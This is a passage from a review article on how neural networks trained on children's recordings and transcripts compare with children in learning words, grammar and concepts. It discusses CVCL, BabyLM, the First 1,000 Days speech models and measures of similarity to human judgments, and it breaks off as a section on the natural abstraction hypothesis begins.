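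The network also learned at a different pace from children. Frank and colleagues converted its training data into waking time and estimated children's scores from parents' reports, assuming that children would guess when they didn't know a word. A word that half the children reportedly knew therefore got an estimated score of 62.5%. The network began learning from little data and then improved gradually. One-year-olds knew few of the words, despite having had more hours of experience than the recordings contain, but they improved rapidly during the second year. The comparison is rough because the network saw the same pairs many times in random order. On a harder vocabulary test designed for children aged 5 to 12, the network scored only 48%, partly because its training data lacked some of the words.

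### What children may have that the networks lack

Infants must overcome weak alignment and cluttered scenes without an encoder trained on 1.7 billion photographs. They may do so by learning more from the same visual experience. The BabyView encoders' low scores reflect DINOv3's training method as well as the video. ZWM learned much more than DINOv3 about motion and depth from children's recordings, but it is an open question whether ZWM's method would also produce a better basis for learning words.

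Hearing names might improve vision, for example by drawing attention to what different cups have in common. Lin and colleagues found that training their networks with words made the image encoders no better at recognising objects and sometimes made them worse. But the networks trained on BabyView had learned hardly any words, so this result counts against current training methods more than against the idea.

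Children may also inherit some of the necessary visual structure. Frank and colleagues point out that their results are compatible with visual representations that are either learned or partly inherited. The results with the off-the-shelf encoder show only that a learner with good visual categories can succeed. An inborn tendency to divide scenes into objects would probably not be enough. BabyMind had ready-made object regions and still gained only 2.6 points over CVCL, and Silva and colleagues found that following the regions from frame to frame accounted for just 0.7 points of that gain. A learner must also represent different cups as similar, which a segmentation model does not do.

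Social cues could help learners match words to their referents by showing which moments are useful. Cartmill, Armstrong and colleagues (2013), in *Quality of early parent input predicts child vocabulary 3 years later*, filmed 50 families when the children were 14 and 18 months old. They showed muted clips to 218 adults, who guessed which noun the parent had said at a beep. For words the child did not yet say, the adults were right 40% of the time when the parent was attending to the object, but only 9% when the object was visible and the parent was attending to something else.

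Some parents gave much clearer clues than others, and adults correctly guessed between 5% and 38% of a parent's words. Children whose parents gave clearer clues had larger vocabularies three years later, even after Cartmill and colleagues allowed for how much the parents talked. Clarity alone accounted for 12% of the variation in vocabulary. The sample was small, and something else about the families may explain part of the correlation.

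An infant's attention also narrows the choice of what a word might refer to. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The infant's view redefines the problem of referential uncertainty*, tracked the eyes of 36 infants, about 19 months old on average, as they played with a parent among 24 toys. In the three seconds after a parent began to name a toy, the infants usually looked either only at that toy or not at it at all, about equally often. When they didn't look at it, they mostly looked at a single other toy. An infant therefore usually has one candidate to consider, while a network that receives the whole frame has many. But the infant's candidate is often wrong, so the infant still has to combine evidence from several occasions. The infants focused on one toy in the same way when nobody was naming anything.

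Very young children may depend more on adults following their attention than on following an adult's. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* describes early studies in which children under two learned a new word only if the adult named what they were already looking at. From 24 months, they also learned when they had to shift their attention to the adult's object. However, infants who followed gaze better at 10 or 11 months had better language scores at 18 months, so the skill may matter before 24 months. The review *Do the Eyes Have It?* discusses whether gaze is a specialised social signal that makes infants ready to learn or just an effective way of directing attention. If it only directs attention, researchers could give a model much of the benefit by recording where infants look. If it is a specialised signal, the model would need to treat people's eyes differently from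 other moving things.

*The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* cites a word-learning model by Yu and Ballard that performed better with social cues. But when Frank and colleagues selected the useful moments for their best network, accuracy rose by only seven points, because the network had already learned most of the common nouns without help. The choice of encoder made a far larger difference. For these nouns, social cues probably help children learn from fewer examples, while good visual categories seem necessary for learning the words well.

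## Learning words and grammar from speech and text alone

Most of what parents say is not about anything in view, so networks that learn words from pictures can use only a small part of it. The rest is still informative, because words with related meanings tend to appear in similar sentences. Several groups have trained networks on speech or text alone to find out how much of a language they can learn from these patterns.

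### What a word's neighbours reveal

Suppose a learner counts how often four words share a sentence with four others, and gets these invented numbers:

| | "stroke" | "asleep" | "drink" | "spilt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| milk | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| juice | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Each row is a list of numbers, so the learner can compare words by cosine, just as researchers compare embeddings. For "cat" and "dog" this gives

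$$\cos=\frac{4\cdot5+3\cdot2+1\cdot1+0\cdot0}{\sqrt{26}\,\sqrt{30}}\approx 0.97$$

"Milk" and "juice" also score 0.97, while "cat" and "milk" score 0.17. The learner can therefore group animals together and drinks together without having seen any of them, even if "cat" and "dog" never occur in the same sentence. This works because people talk about what things do and what can be done with them, and members of a category share many of the same actions and uses. Grammatical classes emerge in a similar way, since the words that follow "the" are mostly nouns and adjectives.

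Language models usually learn to predict the next word or a missing one instead of keeping such a table. Having similar embeddings for "cat" and "dog" helps with these predictions because similar words follow both.

The method also has limits. It puts opposites such as "hot" and "cold" close together, because both occur with "bath" and "too". The counts don't connect words to the world, so a learner with nothing else could not pick out the cat in a photograph. The sentences also come from people who already sort things into animals and drinks, so it is less surprising when a network recovers these categories from speech than when it finds them in video.

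### A separate network for each child

A table like this requires a learner that can already hear separate words, but infants hear speech with few pauses between words. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues started from sound instead, using recordings of eight children from the First 1,000 Days project. They released the study in March 2026, and *Science* published it that autumn. They trained a separate network on each child's recordings, which ranged from 1,900 to 6,600 hours and contained about 6 to 27 million words.

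The network has three parts. An encoder divides the sound into 20-millisecond steps and assigns each step to one of 512 sound units. It learns these units by a method related to DINO, in which a student network receives the input with 80% hidden and learns to predict the units that a teacher network assigned to the hidden parts. A decoder then merges repeats of the same unit and learns to predict the next unit from the ones before it. After "bana", the rest of "banana" is easy to predict, whereas almost anything can follow "the". The third part, a dictionary, stores the sequences that the decoder has learned to predict reliably.

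This network received each child's speech in the order in which the family spoke it, whereas most networks go through shuffled data many times. Training started at a simulated age of two months, and the daily amount of speech rose from two hours to eight by 14 months because babies are awake for longer as they grow. At the end of each day, the program replayed speech from earlier days, favouring recent ones, based on evidence that the sleeping brain reactivates recent experiences. The researchers also held back the decoder's learning at first so that the sound units could settle before the network began to learn sequences.

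### How much the networks learned

Each week, Raviv and colleagues tested the networks on the following week's speech before training them on it. By a simulated age of 12 to 15 months, the networks had learned an average of 37.5 of the 39 English phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. The criterion is fairly lenient, because a phoneme counts as learned once 30% of its occurrences fall on units that stand for that phoneme at least half the time. The network for a girl the researchers call Coral learned every phoneme except the "zh" in "measure", which was too rare in her recordings.

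A word counts as learned after 15 correct predictions, and a prediction is correct if the decoder's confidence stayed high for at least 90% of the word's length. The researchers compared the networks with the children on 649 words from the CDI, a vocabulary checklist for parents. Coral understood 97 of these words at 12 months and, by the researchers' extrapolation, 632 at 24 months. Her network learned nearly all of them at a similar pace. Across the eight children, the networks reached vocabulary milestones (every 10% of the list, up to 90%) within 22 days of the child on average. Coral's network had learned thousands of words by 24 months, including words outside the list.

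Reducing the amount of speech greatly reduced what the network learned:

| Share of Coral's daily speech | Checklist words learned by 24 months |
|---|---|
| 10% (under one hour a day) | none |
| 30% (about 2.6 hours) | 80 of 649 |
| 70% | about 90% of the number learned from all the speech |
| 100% (up to 8 hours) | nearly all |

Rarer words suffered more. With half the speech, the network learned only 19% as many words overall as it did with all of it.

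Replaying speech mattered just as much. The network learned words poorly when it went through the equivalent of each day's speech only one to five times, and it needed about 25 to 30 passes to do well. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова*, a Russian news report on the *Science* version, says that without replay Coral's network had not learned any words by the equivalent of her second birthday. Antipov puts the number of phonemes learned at about 37.

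Raviv and colleagues conclude that everyday speech contains enough structure to teach a learner sounds and words, if the learner gets a lot of it and goes over it again. But their network seems to need more speech than a child does. Coral heard about 10 million words a year at home, so 30% of that is about 250,000 words a month. That is well within Frank's range for ordinary children, and a child who heard that much would normally know far more than 80 of these words by age two.

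The replay is also far more extensive than the comparison with sleep suggests. The model processes the speech 25 times, so eight hours of speech are followed by 192 hours of replay. To match this, a brain would have to replay speech many times faster than people speak. Reducing the speech or replay can also reduce the number of training steps, which determines how long the schedule holds back the decoder. If the researchers left the other settings unchanged in these tests, the decoder may hardly have started learning by age two, and part of the effect of reducing speech or replay would come from the schedule.

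### Why the vocabulary curves match

The close match with each child's vocabulary, an average error of 22 days, is weaker evidence than it looks. It is largely a result of fitting, because the researchers adjusted three settings to that child's own CDI results. They chose how often the network updates its weights so that it would complete about 100,000 training steps by the age at which the child understood 50 words. They timed the decoder's faster learning to the age at which the child knew about half the list. Finally, they tried 25, 30, 35 and 40 passes over the speech and kept the number that gave the best match.

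Antipov reports that networks with identical settings learned at almost the same pace, although the children had learned at different speeds, so the differences between the homes explain little of why one child learned words sooner than another. Raviv and colleagues interpret the settings as differences between the learners themselves. They may be right, but three adjustable numbers per child can fit a learning curve without corresponding to anything in the child.

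Some of the children's curves are partly estimates, too. Parents reported word comprehension only up to 16 months, but the estimated age for understanding half the list ranges from 12 to 22 months, so the ages for the slower children are extrapolations. Three of the networks had only about 14 to 20 months of training data, and the researchers extended their curves in the same way.

The order in which words were learned is a better test, because the researchers did not fit the model to it. They report strong agreement on the order of nouns, though less for the children with shorter recordings. A word enters the dictionary after 15 correct predictions, which favors common words because they have more chances to reach that number. Later mistakes do not remove a word, so the measured vocabulary can only grow.

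The scoring also makes finding words somewhat easier for the network, because the program starts a new segment wherever the transcript marks the beginning of a word, then checks whether the decoder's confidence lasts until the word ends. Passing this check shows that the network can predict the word's sound, but not that it can find the word's beginning on its own. For example, it might have learned "cup of tea" as a single sequence and still get credit for "cup".

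### Clean speech, and words without meanings

The networks learned from synthetic speech rather than the families' voices. The home recordings contained noise, echoes and overlapping speech, so Raviv and colleagues transcribed them automatically and used a speech synthesiser to read the transcripts aloud. About 30% of the passages were in a voice resembling the mother's, and the rest were in seven other women's voices. This kept the words and their order but removed the parents' intonation. It also made the sounds more regular, because the pronunciations came from a system that had already learned to speak English.

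This probably made learning much easier. In *Modeling early phonetic acquisition from child-centered audio data*, Lavechin, de Seyssel and colleagues (2024) trained a simple predictive network and tested whether it became better at distinguishing the sounds of the language it was trained on, as infants do. It did with clean audiobooks, but with recordings made around children it did so only when the researchers made it focus on speech and ignore differences between speakers, pitches and rooms. They argue that infants may well have such biases from birth. The success of the First 1,000 Days networks therefore leaves open how a learner gets clean sequences of sounds from noisy everyday audio.

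The networks also learned only how words sound, not what they mean. A network that can complete "banana" has nothing to connect the word with a fruit. The CDI scores count the words that parents thought their child understood, so the matching curves show two different abilities. Infants also recognise some familiar sound patterns before they learn the meanings, and comparing the networks with infants on that ability would be fairer.

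### What one child's transcripts can teach

When given words as text, a network can learn a good deal about how they are used from very little data. In *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on transcripts of child S, the child whose recordings were also used to train CVCL. At Frank's rates, a child takes between a week and a little over two months to hear as many words as these transcripts contain.

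The networks were trained mainly to predict words from their context. Their word embeddings formed separate clusters for nouns, for verbs that take an object and for verbs that don't. The nouns were also grouped by meaning, with groups such as animals and clothing. The psychologist Jeffrey Elman had obtained similar clusters in 1990, but from sentences in a small artificial language. Wang and colleagues showed that the untidy speech of one household is also regular enough to produce them.

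The grammar tests used pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, and measured whether the network gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The networks became sensitive to some contrasts but did not acquire English grammar as a whole. The contrasts they picked up included agreement between a noun and the word before it ("this cup", not "these cup") and argument structure, meaning the nouns a verb needs around it.

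In *A Systematic Investigation of Learnability from Single Child Linguistic Input*, Qin, Wang and Lake (2024) checked whether these results depended on the child or the network. They trained six network designs on transcripts from three children, including S, and on two other collections for comparison. The results from the three children were consistent with the earlier ones, so the categories are fairly easy to learn from a child's input and don't require a particular kind of network.

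These text models start with words already separated and spelled the same way every time, which is a large advantage over an infant. Their results and those of the First 1,000 Days networks suggest that finding recurring sounds and grouping words by use are each feasible, but none of these studies trained one network to do both from a child's actual audio.

### Grammar from 100 million words

The BabyLM challenge has produced the most evidence about grammar. Its "strict" track limits the training text to 100 million words and its "strict-small" track to 10 million. The rules have tightened since the first round in 2023. A model may now go through its text at most ten times, although it can use unlimited computation (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). An "interaction" track lets a small model learn from a larger one. In 2026, Gul and colleagues added a multilingual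 track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "The toys on the shelf are old" and "The toys on the shelf is old". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

The best small models do about as well on this test as much larger ones. The winner of the strict track in 2023 scored about 85%, and Llama 2, a Meta model trained on two trillion tokens, scored about 84%. Individual people choose the expected sentence about 89% of the time, but the comparison with them is approximate because BabyLM leaves out test sentences with words that are too rare in its training text. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) notes that GPT-BERT won both text tracks in 2024. It scored about 86%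 after training on 100 million words and 81% after 10 million.

GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next word from the words before it and to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. The leading strict-small entry of 2025 on language tasks also filled in hidden words, but changed which ones it hid as training went on. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the organisers' account of the first round, credits the most consistent gains to changes like these, in network design, training task, text preparation and technical settings. Many participants in that round tried to imitate childhood by moving from simple text to harder text. This mostly failed, although one such method brought a significant improvement.

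The models also learn patterns that are harder to detect than agreement. *BabyLM's First Constructions* tested models from the 2024 round on constructions, which are word patterns that carry their own meaning. In "so tired that she fell asleep", the "that" clause gives the result of her being tired, but in "so sure that she was right", it gives what she was sure of. The models could distinguish constructions of this kind even though the sentences look alike.

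This is good evidence against the strong form of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, at least for the rules that BLiMP covers. A network without specialised grammatical knowledge can learn most of them from about as many words as a teenager has heard. With 10 million words, closer to a young child's experience, it still learns many of them. But the training text includes books, subtitles and encyclopedia articles, and a model that learns by filling in blanks can use later words that a listener would not yet have heard. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first round that human-scale data can teach robust generalisations about language, but that the models do not yet learn in cognitively plausible ways.

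High grammar scores also don't mean that the models learn as children do. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes the 2026 round's separate tests for this. One test compares the models' word predictions with how long people take to read each word. Another tracks how predictable each word becomes during training and compares this with the age at which children learn that word.

### Whether speech to children is better training text

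Parents speak to young children in short, repetitive sentences, which might make their speech especially good for learning grammar. Huebner, Sulem and colleagues found early evidence for this in *BabyBERTa* (2021). They trained a small model on 5 million words of speech to children, and its grammatical knowledge was comparable to that of RoBERTa, a standard model trained on about 6,000 times as many words.

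Later comparisons mostly contradict the idea that the kind of speech caused this. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained models on 29 million words of child-directed speech and on similar amounts of other text, including synthetic conversations. They found that child-directed speech was not uniquely valuable, and concluded that children learn efficiently because they are better learners, not because they get better data.

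*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025), by Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, compares models trained on speech to children with models trained on Wikipedia in English, French and German. The Wikipedia models usually did better. The comparison is difficult partly because models do better on test sentences made of words that were common in their training data, so everyday test vocabulary favours the models trained on speech to children, and formal vocabulary favours the Wikipedia models. When the researchers controlled for word frequency, training on speech to children still had no advantage.

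However, all of these models learned from text. Speech to children also has exaggerated intonation, and parents often time it to the child's attention. If the main benefit of speaking this way is to help infants notice speech and find the words in it, comparing transcripts would not show that benefit.

### Whether pictures help with language

Adding images has helped these models surprisingly little. The BabyLM organisers introduced a track for text with images in 2024 and supplied captioned pictures for it, but no entry in the track beat their own baseline models (*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, 2024). Wang and colleagues gave their networks child S's video frames along with the transcripts. The networks became somewhat better at predicting words in context, mainly nouns and verbs, but the way they organised words hardly changed.

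Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024) found in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* that images made word learning more efficient, but almost only when there was little text. The benefit sometimes disappeared once the model could also use the surrounding words. Models that relied mainly on images also differed from models that relied mainly on text in which words they treated as similar.

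The weak effect of images on grammar is not very surprising, since a model can learn that "these" goes with "cups" without knowing what a cup looks like, and a picture rarely shows which of two sentences is grammatical. These models may also gain little from images because current methods are poor at combining them with text. A child who hears "cat" can use both the animal on the sofa and the rest of the sentence.

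## How closely the learned concepts match those of children and adults

A network can pass a word or grammar test and still organise its concepts differently from people. It may place *dog* closer to *sofa* than to *cat*, learn words at a different pace from a child, or make mistakes that no child would make. Researchers look for such differences by comparing networks with people, but few of these comparisons include networks trained on children's recordings. Most of those that do use CVCL, the network that learned words from child S's video.

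### Measuring agreement about similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares every pair in a set of things, correlating a network's similarities with people's similarity ratings. For example, dog, cat, car and truck make six pairs. The numbers below are invented. Network A learned from a household where the dog rides in the truck.

| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
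| dog, cat | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| car, truck | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| dog, car | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| dog, truck | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| cat, car | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| cat, truck | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The correlation with people's judgments is 0.70 for Network A and 0.58 for Network B, so A looks more human-like.

The order reverses on odd-one-out judgments, in which people see three things and choose the one least like the other two. For a network, researchers find the most similar pair among the three and count the remaining item as its choice. Network B agrees with people on all four possible sets of three. Network A differs from them on one, choosing the cat as the odd one out of dog, cat and truck.

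Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how often a thing's closest neighbours are the same for the network as for people. Network B again gets all four right, while A gets three, because the dog's nearest neighbour in A is the truck. Both measures depend only on which similarity is largest, so B gets full credit even though its margins are small. The correlation also depends on how large the differences are.

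Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the full tables of similarities, including each thing's similarity to itself. It first adjusts every entry for the average similarity of the two things involved, then calculates the cosine between the adjusted tables *K* and *L*:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

This gives 0.91 for Network A and 0.86 for B. The scores are high partly because each item is perfectly similar to itself in both tables, which has a large effect in a set of only four. With real embeddings, researchers often use dot products instead of cosines. CKA then mostly reflects the largest differences among the embeddings, which are often between broad groups.

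People's judgments also depend on what they are comparing. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third item is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can match their judgments. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the highest possible score on a large set of odd-one-out judgments at about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing.

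### Encoders trained on one child's recordings

That large set is THINGS, which contains over four million odd-one-out judgments adults made about photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Two studies compared CVCL with similarities derived from these judgments and got very different results.

*DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.175 for CVCL, 0.054 for an untrained network and 0.397 for the best model, a version of CLIP. CVCL's match is weak, but several other models trained on millions of internet images scored between 0.13 and 0.25.

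*Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) reports a correlation with human similarity judgments of 0.68 for CVCL, compared with 0.70 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned pictures, and 0.11 for an untrained network. On another collection of human similarity judgments, CVCL scored 0.43, while most of the internet-trained encoders tested scored between 0.50 and 0.56.

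DevBench used the similarities between individual images, while Vera averaged the embeddings of many small photographs in each of 83 categories, such as kinds of animal and vehicle, and compared the averages. Averaging removes much of the effect of background and viewing angle. Vera's result of 0.68 therefore suggests that CVCL's averages for categories such as mouse, tree and tank are arranged roughly as people would arrange them, but its embedding of a single photograph of a mouse could still be far from where people would put it. CVCL's embeddings also come from a layer that learned from S's speech as well as his video, so they don't show what video alone can teach.

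Neither study reports how often CVCL picks the same odd one out as people. Researchers have tested many internet-trained encoders this way, but they appear not to have published a score for any child-trained one.

### What a moderate correlation can hide

When a set contains many groups, most pairs are of things from different groups. If 1,000 objects fall evenly into 20 groups, only about 5% of the pairs are within a group. A network can therefore get a respectable correlation by separating animals from vehicles, even if it doesn't capture which animals are alike. In the four-item example, a network that gave a similarity of 1 to dog and cat and to car and truck, and 0 to every other pair, would have a correlation of 0.99 with people's similarities.

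Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, tested 27 networks for this problem. Ordinary correlations with the THINGS judgments hardly separated them. Networks trained with labels and most of the self-supervised ones scored around 0.4, and CLIP models around 0.5. The researchers then removed the names of the objects and had a program match the network's objects to people's using only the distances between them:

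$$\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}$$

*D* is the distance between two objects in people's judgments, *D′* is the distance between two objects in the network, and Γ records how strongly the program matches each object on one side to each on the other. If the program matches *i* to *k* and *j* to *l*, the distance between *i* and *j* should be close to the distance between *k* and *l*. If a network arranged objects exactly as people do, the program could match dog to dog and spoon to spoon without using their labels.

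For the best CLIP models, the program matched about 20% of the 1,854 objects correctly. For the self-supervised networks it did no better than chance, although a separate analysis showed that most of them formed broad groups such as animals and clothing. The method is unstable because the search often settles on a poor solution, and many networks trained with labels or captions also scored at chance. But when the researchers took the best solution the search found, most of those networks reached about 10%, while the best self-supervised network reached 1.5%.

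Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language helps networks learn finer distinctions. CLIP's advantage could also come from training on more pictures, but labels helped in the comparisons that used the same ImageNet photographs with and without them. This suggests that an encoder trained only on a child's video would match people on broad groups and little else, but nobody has run this test on one.

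Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found a further gap. They collected three types of odd-one-out judgments, tested several internet-trained encoders on them, and then adjusted the encoders to imitate human judgments.

| What the three images test | Encoders before adjustment | After adjustment | Agreement among people |
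|---|---|---|---|
| How broad categories relate to each other | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Where one category ends and another begins | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The encoders were good at telling which things belong to the same category, but much worse at judging which categories are alike. This is compatible with the broad groups that Takahashi and colleagues found, since a network can put all the lizards together and all the dogs together without placing the two groups near each other. The adjusted encoders could score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other because the correct answer was the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than one person's. Their scores are not evidence of convergence, because these encoders had learned from human judgments.

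One encoder in this study placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background. A network can also reach the right answer through the wrong feature. If the animals in its training photographs mostly stand on grass and the vehicles on roads, it could separate the two perfectly by background. The correlation would then look excellent unless the test included exceptions, such as a dog on a road. This is a serious concern for networks trained on headcam video, which are known to rely on backgrounds.

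### How far a new word extends

Vera's study also compared how CVCL and adults extend a word to new objects. The human data came from 12 online experiments with 520 people, who saw one or three examples of a made-up word and then picked which of 24 pictures the word could also name. The words covered animals, vegetables and vehicles.

For CVCL, Vera averaged the embeddings of the three examples and measured how similar each new picture was to that average. The network accepted a picture if this similarity was at least as high as the lowest similarity between any one example and the average of the other two. More varied examples therefore led it to accept more pictures.

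| Examples of the new word | Other kinds within the broad group, chosen by adults | Accepted by CVCL |
|---|---|---|
| Three of one subtype, such as three Dalmatians | 1% | 0 of 12 |
| Three of one basic kind, such as three breeds of dog | 2% | 6 of 12 |
| Three different kinds, such as three different animals | 77% | 11 of 12 |

Adults hardly ever extended a word taught with three breeds of dog to other animals, but CVCL extended it to half the pictures of other animals. When the three examples were of different kinds, CVCL also accepted 14 of 48 pictures (29%) from unrelated groups, while adults accepted 0.3%. It accepted a turtle for a word taught with vegetables, which adults did in only 3 of 600 sessions. With the same rule, an encoder trained on labelled photographs accepted 10 of the 12 related pictures and none of the 48 unrelated ones, so the rule alone doesn't explain CVCL's mistakes.

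The test has few pictures, and a different rule might give CVCL better results. But another analysis also found a weak match. Adults were less likely to extend a word to pictures whose CVCL embeddings were farther from those of the examples, but this relationship was weaker than with embeddings from an untrained network. CVCL's high correlation on category averages evidently doesn't mean that it extends words as adults do.

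### How the learning curves bend

Children differ from networks in how their learning speeds up. Frank analysed parents' monthly or less frequent reports of which words their children said, for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He modelled the probability *P* that a child says a particular word as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\xi+\kappa\log\frac{t}{a_0}+\log H-\delta$$

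where *t* is the child's age, *a*₀ a reference age, *H* a constant for waking hours, *ξ* the child's basic efficiency at learning, and *δ* the difficulty of the word. The important number is *κ*. If it is 1, the odds that a child says the word grow in proportion to age, as they would if every hour of speech counted equally. If it is higher, later hours count for more.

The estimates of *κ* ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has a 10% chance of saying a word at 20 months, the chance at 24 months would be about 12% with a *κ* of 1, but about 43% with a *κ* of 10.6. Children also need fewer examples as they get older. Frank points out that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

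Frank then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children and measured how quickly each word became predictable. The values of *κ* clustered around 1. He got a similar result when he trained separate models on increasing amounts of text, so repeated passes through the same text did not cause it. The word-learning networks trained on BabyView's video and speech also lacked the steep rise that children show in their second year.

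The comparison doesn't show that children become better at learning from the same evidence, because age in the formula stands for both experience and maturation. A two-year-old has a better memory than a one-year-old, processes speech faster and can pronounce more sounds, which matters because the parents' reports count only words the child says. GPT-2 doesn't mature in these ways, and it only has to predict a word. Frank lists maturation among the possible causes, along with "learning to learn", in which children use words and grammar they already know to work out new ones.

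*Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that the children themselves change gradually. It combined data from many experiments and found that children recognise words faster, more accurately and more consistently from infancy to age five. Word recognition was also closely linked to vocabulary. Faster recognition could cause some of the acceleration, because a child who recognises the familiar words in a sentence sooner has more time to work out the unfamiliar one, but the link alone doesn't show which skill drives the other.

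### Which words and which mistakes come first

If networks and children learned in similar ways, the same words should be hard for both. The evidence for this is mixed. The BabyView networks' accuracy on individual words was modestly related to how hard children find them. DevBench cites a study by Chang and Bergen, who found that the properties of words that predict when language models learn them differ from those that predict when children do. According to Frank, how often people say a word explains only a modest part of when children learn it, because concreteness, grammar and pronunciation also matter.

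DevBench also compares mistakes. In its vocabulary test, people aged three and up heard a word and chose among four pictures, some of them close to the right answer. The researchers measured how far a model's choices differed from people's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\sum_i h_i\log\frac{h_i}{m_i}$$

where *h* and *m* are the shares of people and of the model's choices that go to picture *i*. If 70% of children pick the right picture, 20% a similar one and 5% each of the others, a model with exactly the same pattern scores 0. A model that is also right 70% of the time but spreads its mistakes evenly scores 0.07, so the measure can detect different mistakes at the same accuracy.

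CVCL scored 0.740 on this test, where lower scores mean a closer match to human responses. An untrained network scored the same, and the best CLIP model scored 0.179. CVCL was unlikely to do well because the test includes words that toddlers rarely hear, such as "swordfish". On an easier test with two pictures, using data from children aged 18 to 30 months, CVCL scored 0.060 and the untrained network 0.087. The best models scored about 0.01, which is about how much two halves of the group of children differed from each other. CVCL had therefore learned something relevant, but models trained on the internet matched toddlers' responses much better.

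Among the internet-trained models, weaker ones behaved more like younger children, and stronger ones more like older children and adults. OpenCLIP went through a similar sequence during training. Part of this resemblance to child development may arise because young children and weak models both guess often, which can make their answers similarly spread out even if they know different things.

In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. They gave 22 models that handle text and images six of the tasks the children did, including vocabulary, mathematics and mentally rotating shapes. Across tasks, more capable models had a pattern of difficulty closer to children's, but groups of children were still more similar to each other. Across questions within a task, the similarity between models and children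 was modest at best. For example, children were relatively better at addition and worse at fractions, while the models had most trouble counting objects in pictures.

In mathematics and sentence understanding, the smallest models' mistakes most resembled those of less able children, while the larger models' mistakes most resembled those of more able children. The vocabulary and pattern-completion tasks didn't show this trend. The study included no models trained on children's data, because the team had no access to one that could generate answers. It therefore shows how unevenly internet-trained models match children, but not whether more childlike training would improve the match.

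### Whether adults are the right comparison

Most similarity data come from adults, but a network trained on a toddler's experience might be expected to resemble a toddler. DevBench therefore includes a test based on how long 73 infants aged 4, 10 and 14 months looked at each of two pictures. The correlation with the infants' looking patterns was 0.138 for CVCL and close to zero or below for the internet-trained models, which led the researchers to suggest that CVCL's visual representations were closer to infants'. However, an untrained network scored 0.246, almost as high as the 0.251 correlation between two halves of the infant group, so CVCL's advantage over the internet-trained models may have little to do with what it learned from a child's video.

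Brain recordings suggest that the way people group what they see is still changing in later childhood. In *Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults*, Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 16 eight-year-olds, 11 twelve-year-olds and 20 adults as they looked at 48 pictures of faces, toys, scenes and body parts. They calculated how similar the brain's responses were for each pair of pictures. These similarities followed category, and whether something was alive, about twice as closely in adults as in children. CLIP matched the recordings significantly even at age eight, while models trained only on images matched them better in adults. The groups were small, and recordings from children may be noisier, which could make their categories look weaker than they are.

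Training a language model on a realistic amount of text for a child may be enough for it to match adult brain activity about as well as current models can. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Hosseini and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words predicted brain responses nearly as well as models trained on billions. But these studies usually fit a regression from the model's embeddings to the brain recordings, and larger embeddings give the regression more predictors. In another study in the review, the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed when trained models were compared with untrained ones of the same size. Predicting brain activity well is therefore weaker evidence of shared concepts than it may seem.

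## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the evidence that networks converge

A network trained on one child's recordings can share some of people's broad categories but still apply words to new examples differently. This partial match is easier to interpret if we know whether learners with different designs and data tend to form the same concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that they do. Since 2024, machine-learning researchers have tested a related idea on large networks, and they disagree about the results.

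### Three separate claims

Wentworth's hypothesis combines three claims, one each about the world, people and learners, and any of them could be true without the others.

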